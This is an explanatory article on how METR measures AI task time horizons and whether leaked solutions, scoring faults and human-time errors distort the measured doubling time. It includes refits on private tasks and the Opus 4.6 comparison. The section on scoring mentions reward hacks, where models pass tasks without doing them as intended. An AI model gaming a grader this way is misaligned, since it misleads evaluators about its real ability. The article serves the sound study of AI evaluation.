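# How far contamination and benchmark artifacts distort the measured doubling time of AI task horizons

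## How time horizons and their doubling times are measured

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. When horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, the leading models from 2019 to 2025 fall near a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which is how long the leading models' time horizon takes to double.

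METR first estimated a doubling time of about 7 months, and its latest estimate is about half that. Forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete projects that take a person a month or more, so an error in the doubling time shifts their dates. Such an error could come from solutions that leaked into training data, faulty scoring, the choice of tasks, poor estimates of how long the tasks take people, or the statistical analysis. Each of these errors arises at a different step of METR's procedure.

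The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The hours also refer to work that one person would have to do in sequence. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

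### Tasks and human times

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote this set to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks come mainly from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of tasks that take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. In a 9-minute task, the model has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute one, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last 7 are difficult research-engineering problems in machine learning from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours.

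A program scores every task, which makes the tasks tidier than most paid work. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the model works or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but their success rates rose over time at similar speeds on both. Messiness therefore seems to be more of a reason to doubt the measured time horizons than their doubling time, at least over the range of messiness in these tasks.

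Each task then needs a human completion time. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR calls a timed attempt a baseline. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

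A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable baselines and estimated the time themselves. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. In the release note for TH1.1, the enlarged task suite that replaced TH1, METR (2026) states that it had baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The rest of the method treats every human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) set out to remove this simplification in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

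The measured horizon also depends on whom METR times. Its baseliners don't know the project they are working on, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own internal code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Models succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a newcomer, which may take someone who knows the code only minutes.

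### Running the models

A language model only produces text, so METR combines it with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its exchange with the computer. METR first adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability, then tests the model on a separate, larger set. In the 2025 paper, each model attempted each task about 8 times; METR now runs 6 attempts per task. Every attempt has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may produce.

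METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, it sets the threshold for success at human level. On HCAST, the threshold is the score that the human baseliners were aiming for. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also searches the records of attempts for reward hacks, in which the model got a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers decide which scores to change.

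### From success rates to a horizon

For each model METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fit finds the 50% time horizon h and the parameter β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2. To keep large groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

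The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, σ(x) equals 0.8 when x = log 4. Setting β(log h − log t) equal to log 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Two invented models show how the numbers work. Both attempt the same four tasks, and B came out a year after A.

| Human time of task | Success rate of model A | Success rate of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
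| 1 hour | 50% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

A logistic curve with β = 1 matches each column, apart from rounding. The 50% horizon is 1 hour for model A and 4 hours for model B. Each model's 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/1), or a quarter, of its 50% horizon, which gives 15 minutes for A and 1 hour for B.

Real models are close to this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which by the formula corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

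A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can mean that a model completes the same half every time, or that it completes each task half the time. METR's methods page reports a mixture for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. It predicts averages much better than single tasks. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged over all models.

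The logistic curve also assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 3 to 30 minutes or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues call the fit fairly good but note a jump in success rates where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption and estimates the shape of the curve from the data.

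### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line to the natural logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the date each developer announced its model. If the line rises by s per month, the doubling time is (log 2)/s months. Model A has a horizon of 1 hour, and model B, announced 12 months later, has a horizon of 4 hours, so s = (log 4)/12, or about 0.116, and the doubling time is 6 months. With more than two models, the points don't lie exactly on a line, so METR uses ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

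The 80% horizons of the two invented models also double every 6 months, but only because both models have the same β. If model B's β were 0.77, its success rate would fall more gradually with task length, its 80% horizon would be 40 minutes, and the 80% doubling time would be about 8.5 months. Kwa and colleagues found almost no difference in METR's data, with a doubling time of 207 days from the 50% horizons and 204 days from the 80% horizons.

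Their 95% confidence interval for the 207-day doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. It comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The procedure draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It then recomputes every horizon and refits the line through them to get a new doubling time. The spread of doubling times over 10,000 repetitions gives the interval.

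The same procedure gives much wider intervals for single models. METR (2026) cites the TH1 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Intervals had usually extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction, but this one was wider because TH1 had few tasks that the model could not do. The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons used to calculate it because the errors in those horizons are correlated. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and a sample that happens to contain easier ones raises every model's estimated horizon. This shifts the whole trend line up but changes its slope little.

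A bootstrap resamples METR's human times and pass marks without correcting them. If a whole class of tasks has the wrong human time, or if newer models have seen the answers to some tasks, the error affects all 10,000 samples. Kwa and colleagues tested random errors in human time separately and found that they made little difference to a forecast from the trend, but they allow that systematic biases could matter more. The interval of 166 to 240 days therefore reflects random variation from choosing tasks and running models, but doesn't account for bias in the test.

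### The published doubling times

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days, or about 7 months, from 2019 to early 2025. They saw signs that growth had recently sped up. The o3 model lay above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and without the SWAA tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period. They gave less weight to the trend since 2024, which was based on only seven models.

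In January 2026 METR published new estimates from TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161. For the whole period since 2019 it was 196 days, the same as METR had obtained from TH1 with the models then available. By May 2026 this suite, too, had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, used a newer and harder suite (TH2) and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

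A task horizon that doubles every 207 days (about 7 months) grows about 3.4-fold in a year, compared with about 7-fold at 131 days and about 10-fold at 3.6 months. But these doubling times cover different years and different tasks, so the drop from 7 months to 3.6 cannot be attributed entirely to faster AI progress.

Two kinds of distortion could make any of these figures wrong. One is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include tasks or solutions from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), or close copies of them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, is exposed to contamination because its tasks come from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib, whose developers' fixes are public. A model trained on the repaired code may be able to reproduce a fix from memory. METR keeps some of its tasks private for comparison, and tests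 open-source models on them only through hosting companies that retain no data.

A benchmark artifact is any part of a measured result that comes from how people built, scored or analysed the test rather than from the model's ability. While preparing TH1.1, METR removed 15 tasks from its own suite and changed 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring program contained errors. If a scoring program accepts a wrong answer to an eight-hour task, the fit counts it as a success and the model's measured horizon goes up.

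## Which measurement errors change a doubling time

An error in measured horizons changes the doubling time only if it affects older and newer models differently. If all of METR's human times were double their true values, every model's horizon would be doubled too. On a log scale, the trend line would sit higher, but its slope would stay the same.

### Level errors and slope errors

With logarithms to base 2, a rise of 1 means one doubling. For a model released on date d,

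log₂ H(d) = log₂ H\*(d) + b(d)

Here H is the measured horizon, H\* is the true horizon, and b is the bias, counted in doublings. The true horizon depends on the kind of task considered. Nguyen and Fithian treat a task suite as a sample from a wider distribution of tasks, so H\* is a model's horizon on that whole distribution. The bias b is then the number of doublings that leaked solutions, faulty scoring, wrong human times or a poor fit add to H\*.

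If the true horizon grows by g doublings a year and the bias grows by r doublings a year, the measured horizon grows by g + r. The true doubling time is 1/g years, and the measured one is 1/(g + r). A constant bias (r = 0) is a level error and does not change the doubling time, while a bias that rises or falls with release date is a slope error. On a log scale, the slope of a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the heights of its points, so the measured slope equals the slope fitted to the true values plus the slope fitted to the biases, even if the bias changes unevenly.

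Time horizons can differ greatly in length between domains but grow at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings, yet the two grew at similar rates. Errors in the growth rate affect forecasts far more than errors in the horizon's length. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon would delay the forecast date for month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

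### How large a slope error would have to be

METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 corresponds to 2.79 doublings a year (365/131), and its long-run figure of 196 days corresponds to 1.86. If the true doubling time is still 196 days, the bias must have grown by the difference, about 0.92 doublings a year.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 35 months later. Over that time the bias would have grown by about 2.7 doublings, and 2^2.7 is about 6.5. Measurement errors would have had to inflate Opus 4.6's horizon 6.5 times more than GPT-4's. Smaller slope errors have smaller effects:

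| Growth of the bias (doublings a year) | Inflation of a February 2026 horizon relative to a March 2023 one | True doubling time when the measured one is 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.6 times | 120 days |
| 0 | 1 times | 131 days |
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 136 days |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 144 days |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 160 days |
| 0.92 | 6.5 times | 196 days |

The error would have to be even larger for the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. For the true figure to be 7 months, the bias would have to grow by 1.6 doublings, or about threefold, every year.

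One badly measured model has little effect on the doubling time. With eleven models spaced evenly over three years, an error that doubles the newest model's measured horizon adds only 0.15 doublings a year to the slope, so a true doubling time of 139 days would be measured as 131 days. The same error in the middle model would not change the slope.

METR has already found and fixed one slope error. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described a mistaken extra term that made every fitted success curve slightly too flat. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. When METR removed the term in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. If GPT-4's horizon had stayed the same, an error of that size would have added about 0.11 doublings a year to the measured growth. Correcting it would lengthen a doubling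 time of 131 days to 136, so the mistake explains little of the apparent acceleration.

### Human times that are wrong by different amounts

The horizons of newer models depend on longer tasks. An error in human time that varies with task length therefore becomes a slope error.

Suppose METR's times are right for its shortest tasks and double the true times for its longest, with the error growing evenly in between on a logarithmic scale. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, which METR would record as 14.3. The measured horizon would then grow 14.3/13.3 times as fast as the true one, so a measured doubling time of 207 days would mean a true doubling time of 223 days. METR expects such timing errors to have little effect on the long-run trend because the tasks span such a wide range.

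The argument is weaker for recent years. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated times could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. If the estimates were double the true times for long tasks only, only the newest models' horizons would be overstated. If that overstatement amounted to one doubling over the 35 months since GPT-4, the corrected doubling time would be 149 days instead of 131.

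The recorded times of long tasks could be wrong in either direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), written under a pseudonym by someone who contributed one task, describes a bias each way. Times measured from human attempts may be too short, because people could give up, mostly had to stop at eight hours, and were counted only if they succeeded. A task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 100 hours would therefore get about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 10. Estimated times may be too long. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a hired tester, and both contributor and tester earned more if that number was higher. METR's data list the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

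Because the tasks with estimated lengths are mostly the hard ones, the two biases together would make progress look too fast. But when abstractapplic removed those tasks, the forecast from the 2025 data barely changed. METR may have corrected its estimates well, or the models of the time may have failed those tasks regardless of their recorded length. If the second explanation is right, the biases could still affect results for newer models, which can solve some of those tasks.

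METR times people who are new to a project, which can produce a similar error. It would be a level error if familiarity with the code saved the same proportion of time on every task, but the proportion varied in the 2025 paper's small test on METR's own code. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers on three issues that maintainers fixed in 5 minutes, but less than 6 times as long on one that took maintainers 20 minutes. If that pattern held generally, horizons measured in maintainers' time would be shorter and would grow faster. Four issues are too few to establish the pattern, and the solution to the longest one still needed changes before METR could use it.

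SWE-bench Verified shows the same effect more clearly. Its annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who knew the code a little. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to tasks in the shortest category, but their contractors needed about 33 minutes on four of them. For two tasks in the 1-to-4-hour category, the estimate was close to the contractors' times. As a result, the horizon of Claude 3 Opus, an early 2024 model, was 7.8 times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks. The underestimates lowered the weaker models' measured horizons and made growth look faster than it was.

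### Errors that hide ability

Other errors make new models look worse than they are, which makes the measured doubling time too long. For example, a scoring program that rejects correct answers to a long task doesn't affect the score of a model that can't solve the task. As models improve, more of them solve the task and are wrongly marked as failing, so measured horizons fall further below the true ones.

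Preparation can have the same effect. For the 2025 paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get good performance. It ran the other models on the same scaffolds with few or no changes. If limited preparation lowered every model's horizon by the same factor, it would be a level error and leave the doubling time unchanged. If newer models lose more from an unsuitable scaffold or from a limit on how much text they may produce, horizons are growing faster than measured.

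The TH1.1 task suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it cannot measure whether a model could complete 100-hour tasks. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which we cannot test with METR's public data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished faster than others, making the recorded times for those tasks too short. The newest models' measured horizons would then also be too short.

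### Why contamination may grow with release date

Solutions posted on the internet usually stay there, and developers train later models on text collected later. abstractapplic argues from this that later models' training data can only contain more of the benchmark than earlier models' data did. The contributor wrote the HCAST task in April 2024, so models before OpenAI's GPT-4o, released the following month, cannot have trained on it. The apparent acceleration also begins around GPT-4o, so contamination is a plausible cause.

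According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of leading models.

Exposure can grow without the bias growing. A leaked solution raises a model's score only if the model has memorised it and could not have solved the task without it. Solutions that were public before GPT-4's training have been available to every model since. If all of these models had memorised them equally well, the solutions would cause little more than a level error in the trend since 2023. Developers can also remove known benchmarks from their training data. METR asks them not to train on its public tasks, and it stores the RE-Bench solutions in compressed files so that programs collecting text from the web will miss them. The bias from public solutions also has a limit, because once a model has memorised all of them,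 its successors can gain nothing more from them.

Developers can also train models on tasks that only resemble the benchmark's. METR notes that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, even without meaning to. This training inflates a horizon only to the extent that the gains don't carry over to other work, because gains that do carry over make the model more capable.

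### Why a few leaked tasks matter more at the top of a suite

Only 14 tasks in TH1 took people between one and four hours, according to the same post, and most of the leading models' horizons in 2025 fell in or near that range. The range spans two doublings of human time, so it has an average of 7 tasks per doubling.

When a logistic curve's steepness β is fixed, the fitted horizon is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number. If tasks are evenly spaced at 7 per doubling and equally weighted, a model in the middle of the suite needs 7 more successes to double its horizon. Each extra success raises the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. Two successes from leaked solutions would raise it by 22%.

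When the model's horizon equals the length of the longest task in the suite, each extra success moves the estimated log horizon about twice as far as in the middle of the suite. A longer horizon still implies more successes on the existing tasks, but the suite has no tasks beyond that length to add more, so a small rise in log horizon adds only half as many expected successes. With β = 1, the same two leaked solutions would raise the horizon by 56%. The effect grows as the model moves beyond the suite. If it already completes the longest tasks 80% of the time, each extra success moves the log horizon about five times as far as in the middle. METR also lets β vary between models, which makes the estimate at the edge even less certain.

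The same number of leaked tasks produces a larger bias in a stronger model, so contamination can cause a slope error even if later models have seen no more solutions than earlier ones. All five eight-hour RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1 are public.

*How to game the METR plot* takes this reasoning further and argues that the logistic fit produces an exponential trend almost automatically, since each newly solved task multiplies the horizon. This is partly right, because with evenly spaced tasks, a steady number of new successes each year does give exponential growth. But the fit doesn't determine how many new successes there are each year or whether that number stays steady. Nguyen and Fithian observe that release dates aren't used to fit the horizons. The growth therefore has to come from the models' results.

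### What each hypothesis predicts

METR can compute each model's horizon twice, once from all tasks and once from private tasks only. If leaked solutions explain the fast growth since 2023, the ratio of the all-task horizon to the private-task horizon should rise with release date. To explain all of the difference between doubling times of 131 and 196 days, that ratio would have to be about 6.5 times higher for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-4. If GPT-4's two horizons were equal, Opus 4.6, with an all-task horizon of about 12 hours, would then have a private-task horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes, but METR measured 7 hours 11 minutes.

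If contamination is absent, or inflates every model's horizon equally, the ratio should stay about the same from GPT-4 onwards. The public tasks may be easier or harder for models than private tasks of the same length, so the ratio need not equal 1, and the relevant evidence is how it changes from model to model.

The ratio could also rise without contamination. RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, so a model that had become much better at optimisation would do better on the public tasks without having seen a solution. Some contamination could also leave the ratio steady. METR labels tasks "private" based only on what it knows, and abstractapplic points out that METR could hardly have found out if a contributor had reused a task's ideas elsewhere or posted its solution. Training on similar tasks would raise scores on both public and private tasks, so this comparison cannot detect it.

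Publication dates allow a sharper test for contamination. If models learn a task's solution from the web, their success on it should jump once their training data extend past the date the solution appeared, while their success on private tasks of similar length should not.

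## Results on private tasks only

In May 2025, the HCAST contributor abstractapplic refitted METR's trend using only private tasks. In March 2026, METR compared each model's horizon on all tasks with its horizon on private ones. Both results depend on which tasks count as private.

### How many of the tasks are public

METR labels HCAST tasks by how much of each is on the internet. According to abstractapplic, only METR has seen and used a "fully private" task, a "public problem" is online without its solution, and a "public solution" is online with it. "Easy to memorize" means that the solution is public and looks especially easy for a language model to learn from its training data. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, commented under abstractapplic's post that the paper used 32 fully private tasks, 22 public problems, 17 public solutions, 18 easy-to-memorize tasks and 2 "semi-private"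 tasks.

These add up to 91 tasks, while the paper has 97 that take a minute or more, not counting RE-Bench. The other six are probably the ones Kwa and colleagues mention separately: one from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and five that involve writing code to withstand an adversary. Of the 91 labelled tasks, 35 (38%) had public solutions and 57 (63%) had at least a public task statement.

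Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique in Transformer, reached similar figures without Kwa's count. His 34% refers to the whole HCAST collection, in which 64 tasks have public solutions. To find out how many of these were in the 2025 paper, he matched 35 of its 46 HCAST task families to the contamination risks METR had published for each. Eleven families had public solutions and another ten had public statements, a total he describes as almost two thirds.

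METR's own figure for TH1.1 is much lower than Witkin's 34%. It counts about 15% of the suite as public, made up of 1 of 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks. The figures differ partly because METR's percentage includes the SWAA tasks and Witkin's does not. METR also counts a task as public only if both its statement and its solution are public.

| Tasks counted | Solution public | At least the statement public |
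|---|---|---|
| All of HCAST (Transformer) | 34% | not given |
| 35 HCAST families in the 2025 paper (Transformer) | 31% | 60% |
| 91 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper (Kwa's count) | 38% | 63% |
| 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 (METR) | 18% | not given |
| All 228 tasks in TH1.1 (METR) | 15% | not given |

The number of HCAST tasks with public solutions also fell, from 35 to 28, even though the suite grew, perhaps because METR dropped some of them when it prepared TH1.1. The labels for the RE-Bench tasks have changed too. In 2025 Megan Kinniment of METR described these tasks as public problems rather than public solutions, because METR keeps their solutions in compressed files, but the 2026 count lists all five as having public solutions. If most of the 22 public problems in Kwa's count are still in the suite, some of the tasks that METR now calls private have problem statements online.

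The 15% figure understates how much public tasks can affect the measured horizons of recent models. SWAA tasks take people less than a minute, so they have little influence on a horizon of several hours. Without them, 33 of the remaining 162 tasks (20%) are public. These include the five RE-Bench tasks, which are among the longest in the suite, and each success on the longest tasks affects these horizons most.

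Witkin argues that because leaks raise success on only some tasks, they distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. But an uneven effect changes the doubling time only if newer models gain more from the leaks, as they could if the leaked tasks are mostly long. Witkin considers contamination a minor problem compared with METR's human completion times.

### The 2025 refit

After reproducing the paper's main results, abstractapplic repeated the analysis with only the fully private HCAST tasks. With all tasks included, the extrapolated trend reached month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 when fitted only to models since GPT-4o. With only private tasks, these dates moved to mid-2039 and mid-2032. Here a month means 730 hours of clock time, which is 9.5 doublings from one hour, roughly the horizon of the best model in early 2025. Reaching 730 hours in mid-2039 implies a doubling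 time of about 18 months.

Kinniment replied that a result like this, if correct, would force METR to rethink its task suite and analysis, but she suspected the filter was at fault. By keeping only HCAST tasks, abstractapplic had removed every task shorter than a minute. METR has not published those SWAA tasks, so she would count them as fully private. Without them, models from before 2023 fail everything and have no measurable horizon. The trend line then covers about two years instead of six, and small errors in individual horizon estimates can change its slope a lot. METR had seen this problem in an early version of its graph, which used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending that line by 12 months gave a 95% interval from 30 minutes to 2 years.

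In response, abstractapplic put the SWAA tasks back, restored the three early models and changed the target to 167 working hours. The projected date for reaching it became mid-2030 using all models, half a year later than on the full set of tasks, and mid-2029 using only models since GPT-4o, two years later than on the full set. Since 167 hours is 7.4 doublings from one hour, mid-2030 implies a doubling time of eight to nine months. Kwa's refit on the 32 private tasks plus SWAA gave a doubling time of roughly 8 months, with much wider error bars than in the paper. Eight months is about the upper end of the paper's original interval of 166 to 240 days.

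Lengthening the doubling time from 207 days to 8 months means about 1.5 fewer doublings over six years. If the difference built up evenly, the factor by which horizons grew from 2019 to 2025 was about a third as large on private tasks as on all tasks. Contamination may be the cause, or private HCAST tasks may be harder for models than public ones of the same length. The horizons of the earliest models depend on SWAA tasks, which the filter leaves in place, so harder HCAST tasks would lower only the later horizons and make growth look slower.

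The two-year delay for recent models matters more for whether growth has sped up. If we again count from a one-hour horizon in early 2025, a date of mid-2027 implies a doubling time of about 4 months, and a date of mid-2029 implies about 7 months. Taken at face value, this means the acceleration since GPT-4o nearly disappears on private tasks. But the estimate uses a handful of models and only 32 tasks longer than a minute. Kwa noted that among those of the 32 tasks that take people less than an hour, it is hard to tell whether longer tasks are more difficult for models at all.

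He also estimated how much precision the first version of the refit had lost. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so going from 170 tasks to 32 makes the error bars √(170/32), or about 2.3, times wider. Losing the early models also shortens the trend line to a third of the original period, which makes its slope about three times as uncertain, because the same error in a horizon tilts a short line more than a long one. Together, the two factors make the slope about 6.9 times as uncertain. This estimate is rough because it treats all tasks as equally informative and ignores the smaller number of models.

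Widening the paper's interval by a factor of 6.9 would leave the doubling time almost unconstrained. The interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year, or about 0.34 either side of the centre. If it were 6.9 times wider, it would run from horizons that shrink by 0.6 doublings a year to horizons that double every three months. Kwa ran into the same problem when he excluded SWAA and RE-Bench. METR's program stopped because the slope was sometimes negative. When he suppressed the errors and used the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. That range includes both the paper's central estimate of mid-2029 and abstractapplic's mid-2039.

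### METR's comparison on TH1.1

TH1.1 gave METR many more private tasks. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks. If older models' 80% horizons did not also fall, the doubling time of the 80% horizon would be longer on private tasks.

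To find out where the fall came from, METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed at least once.

| Public task | Success rate of Opus 4.5 | Success rate of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 (find a hidden function) | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
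| RE-Bench: get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the Rust language | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: predict the best model size from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair a language model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

On average, Opus 4.5 completed 1 of these six tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 4.7. RE-Bench accounts for 2.9 of the 3.7 extra successes. Six tasks can move the horizon this far because Opus 4.6 is near the limit of what the suite can measure.

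Leaked solutions would produce this pattern, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. It favours the explanation that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. Anthropic's report on the model describes strong results on similar AI research tasks. METR suspects that the case mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

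The table gives some support to METR's view. METR published RE-Bench in 2024, so the developers of earlier models could also have collected it, but Opus 4.5 completed only one of the five tasks reliably. A leak would explain the difference only if it had reached Opus 4.6 and largely missed Opus 4.5, which the same company released a few months earlier. A public solution also didn't help either model on the first task in the table. The jump in symbolic regression fits the optimisation explanation less well, but it is a single task.

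This evidence does not rule out training on similar problems. Anthropic's answer concerns the public tasks themselves, and a check for memorised text would not detect practice on other optimisation exercises. If such practice made Opus 4.6 better at optimisation generally, its RE-Bench scores reflect real ability. Its 12-hour horizon would still misrepresent its performance on other long tasks, because five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more come from RE-Bench.

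Part of the gap may also come from errors in the human times. METR recalculated both of Opus 4.6's horizons, adjusting for random error in those times. Under its standard fit they became 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on private ones, a difference of 30% instead of 40%. Three other fits gave differences of 24 to 29%. The adjustment is very uncertain, but the gap remains under all four fits.

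### What the fall would do to the doubling time

The fall from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes is a factor of 1.67, or 0.74 doublings. If all of it is bias, GPT-4's horizon had none, and the bias grew evenly over the 35 months between the two models, then bias added 0.25 doublings a year to the measured growth. Without it, the doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023 would be 144 days instead of 131. If GPT-4's horizon differed by up to 10% between all tasks and private ones, the corrected doubling time could be between 141 and 147 days.

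METR published the 131-day doubling time in January 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so that model's horizon cannot have affected it. If the horizons of the newest models in that trend were inflated by 10% and GPT-4's not at all, an evenly growing bias would shorten the measured doubling time from 134 days to 131. This would explain only 3 of the 65 days between 131 and the long-run figure of 196. METR also did not find a steadily growing bias, since the other models' horizons moved by 5 to 10% in both directions when only private tasks were counted.

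The comparison on TH1.1 is better evidence than the 2025 refit because it uses about 190 private tasks, roughly 130 of them from HCAST. Its results make it unlikely that published solutions caused most of the acceleration measured up to January 2026. The evidence is weaker for 80% horizons, because the changes were larger and more often in the direction expected from contamination.

### How private the private tasks are

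abstractapplic treats the labels as upper bounds on privacy because they reflect only what METR knows. Someone unconnected with METR could have written a nearly identical task, or posted a solution to a public problem where METR would not see it. If some private tasks did leak, horizons on private tasks are also too high, and the comparison understates contamination.

METR withholds the content of most HCAST tasks to keep developers from training on them, by accident or on purpose. It also has to protect that content from intruders. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information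 in either case. Testing a closed model also sends the tasks through its developer's servers, so their privacy depends partly on what the developer keeps.

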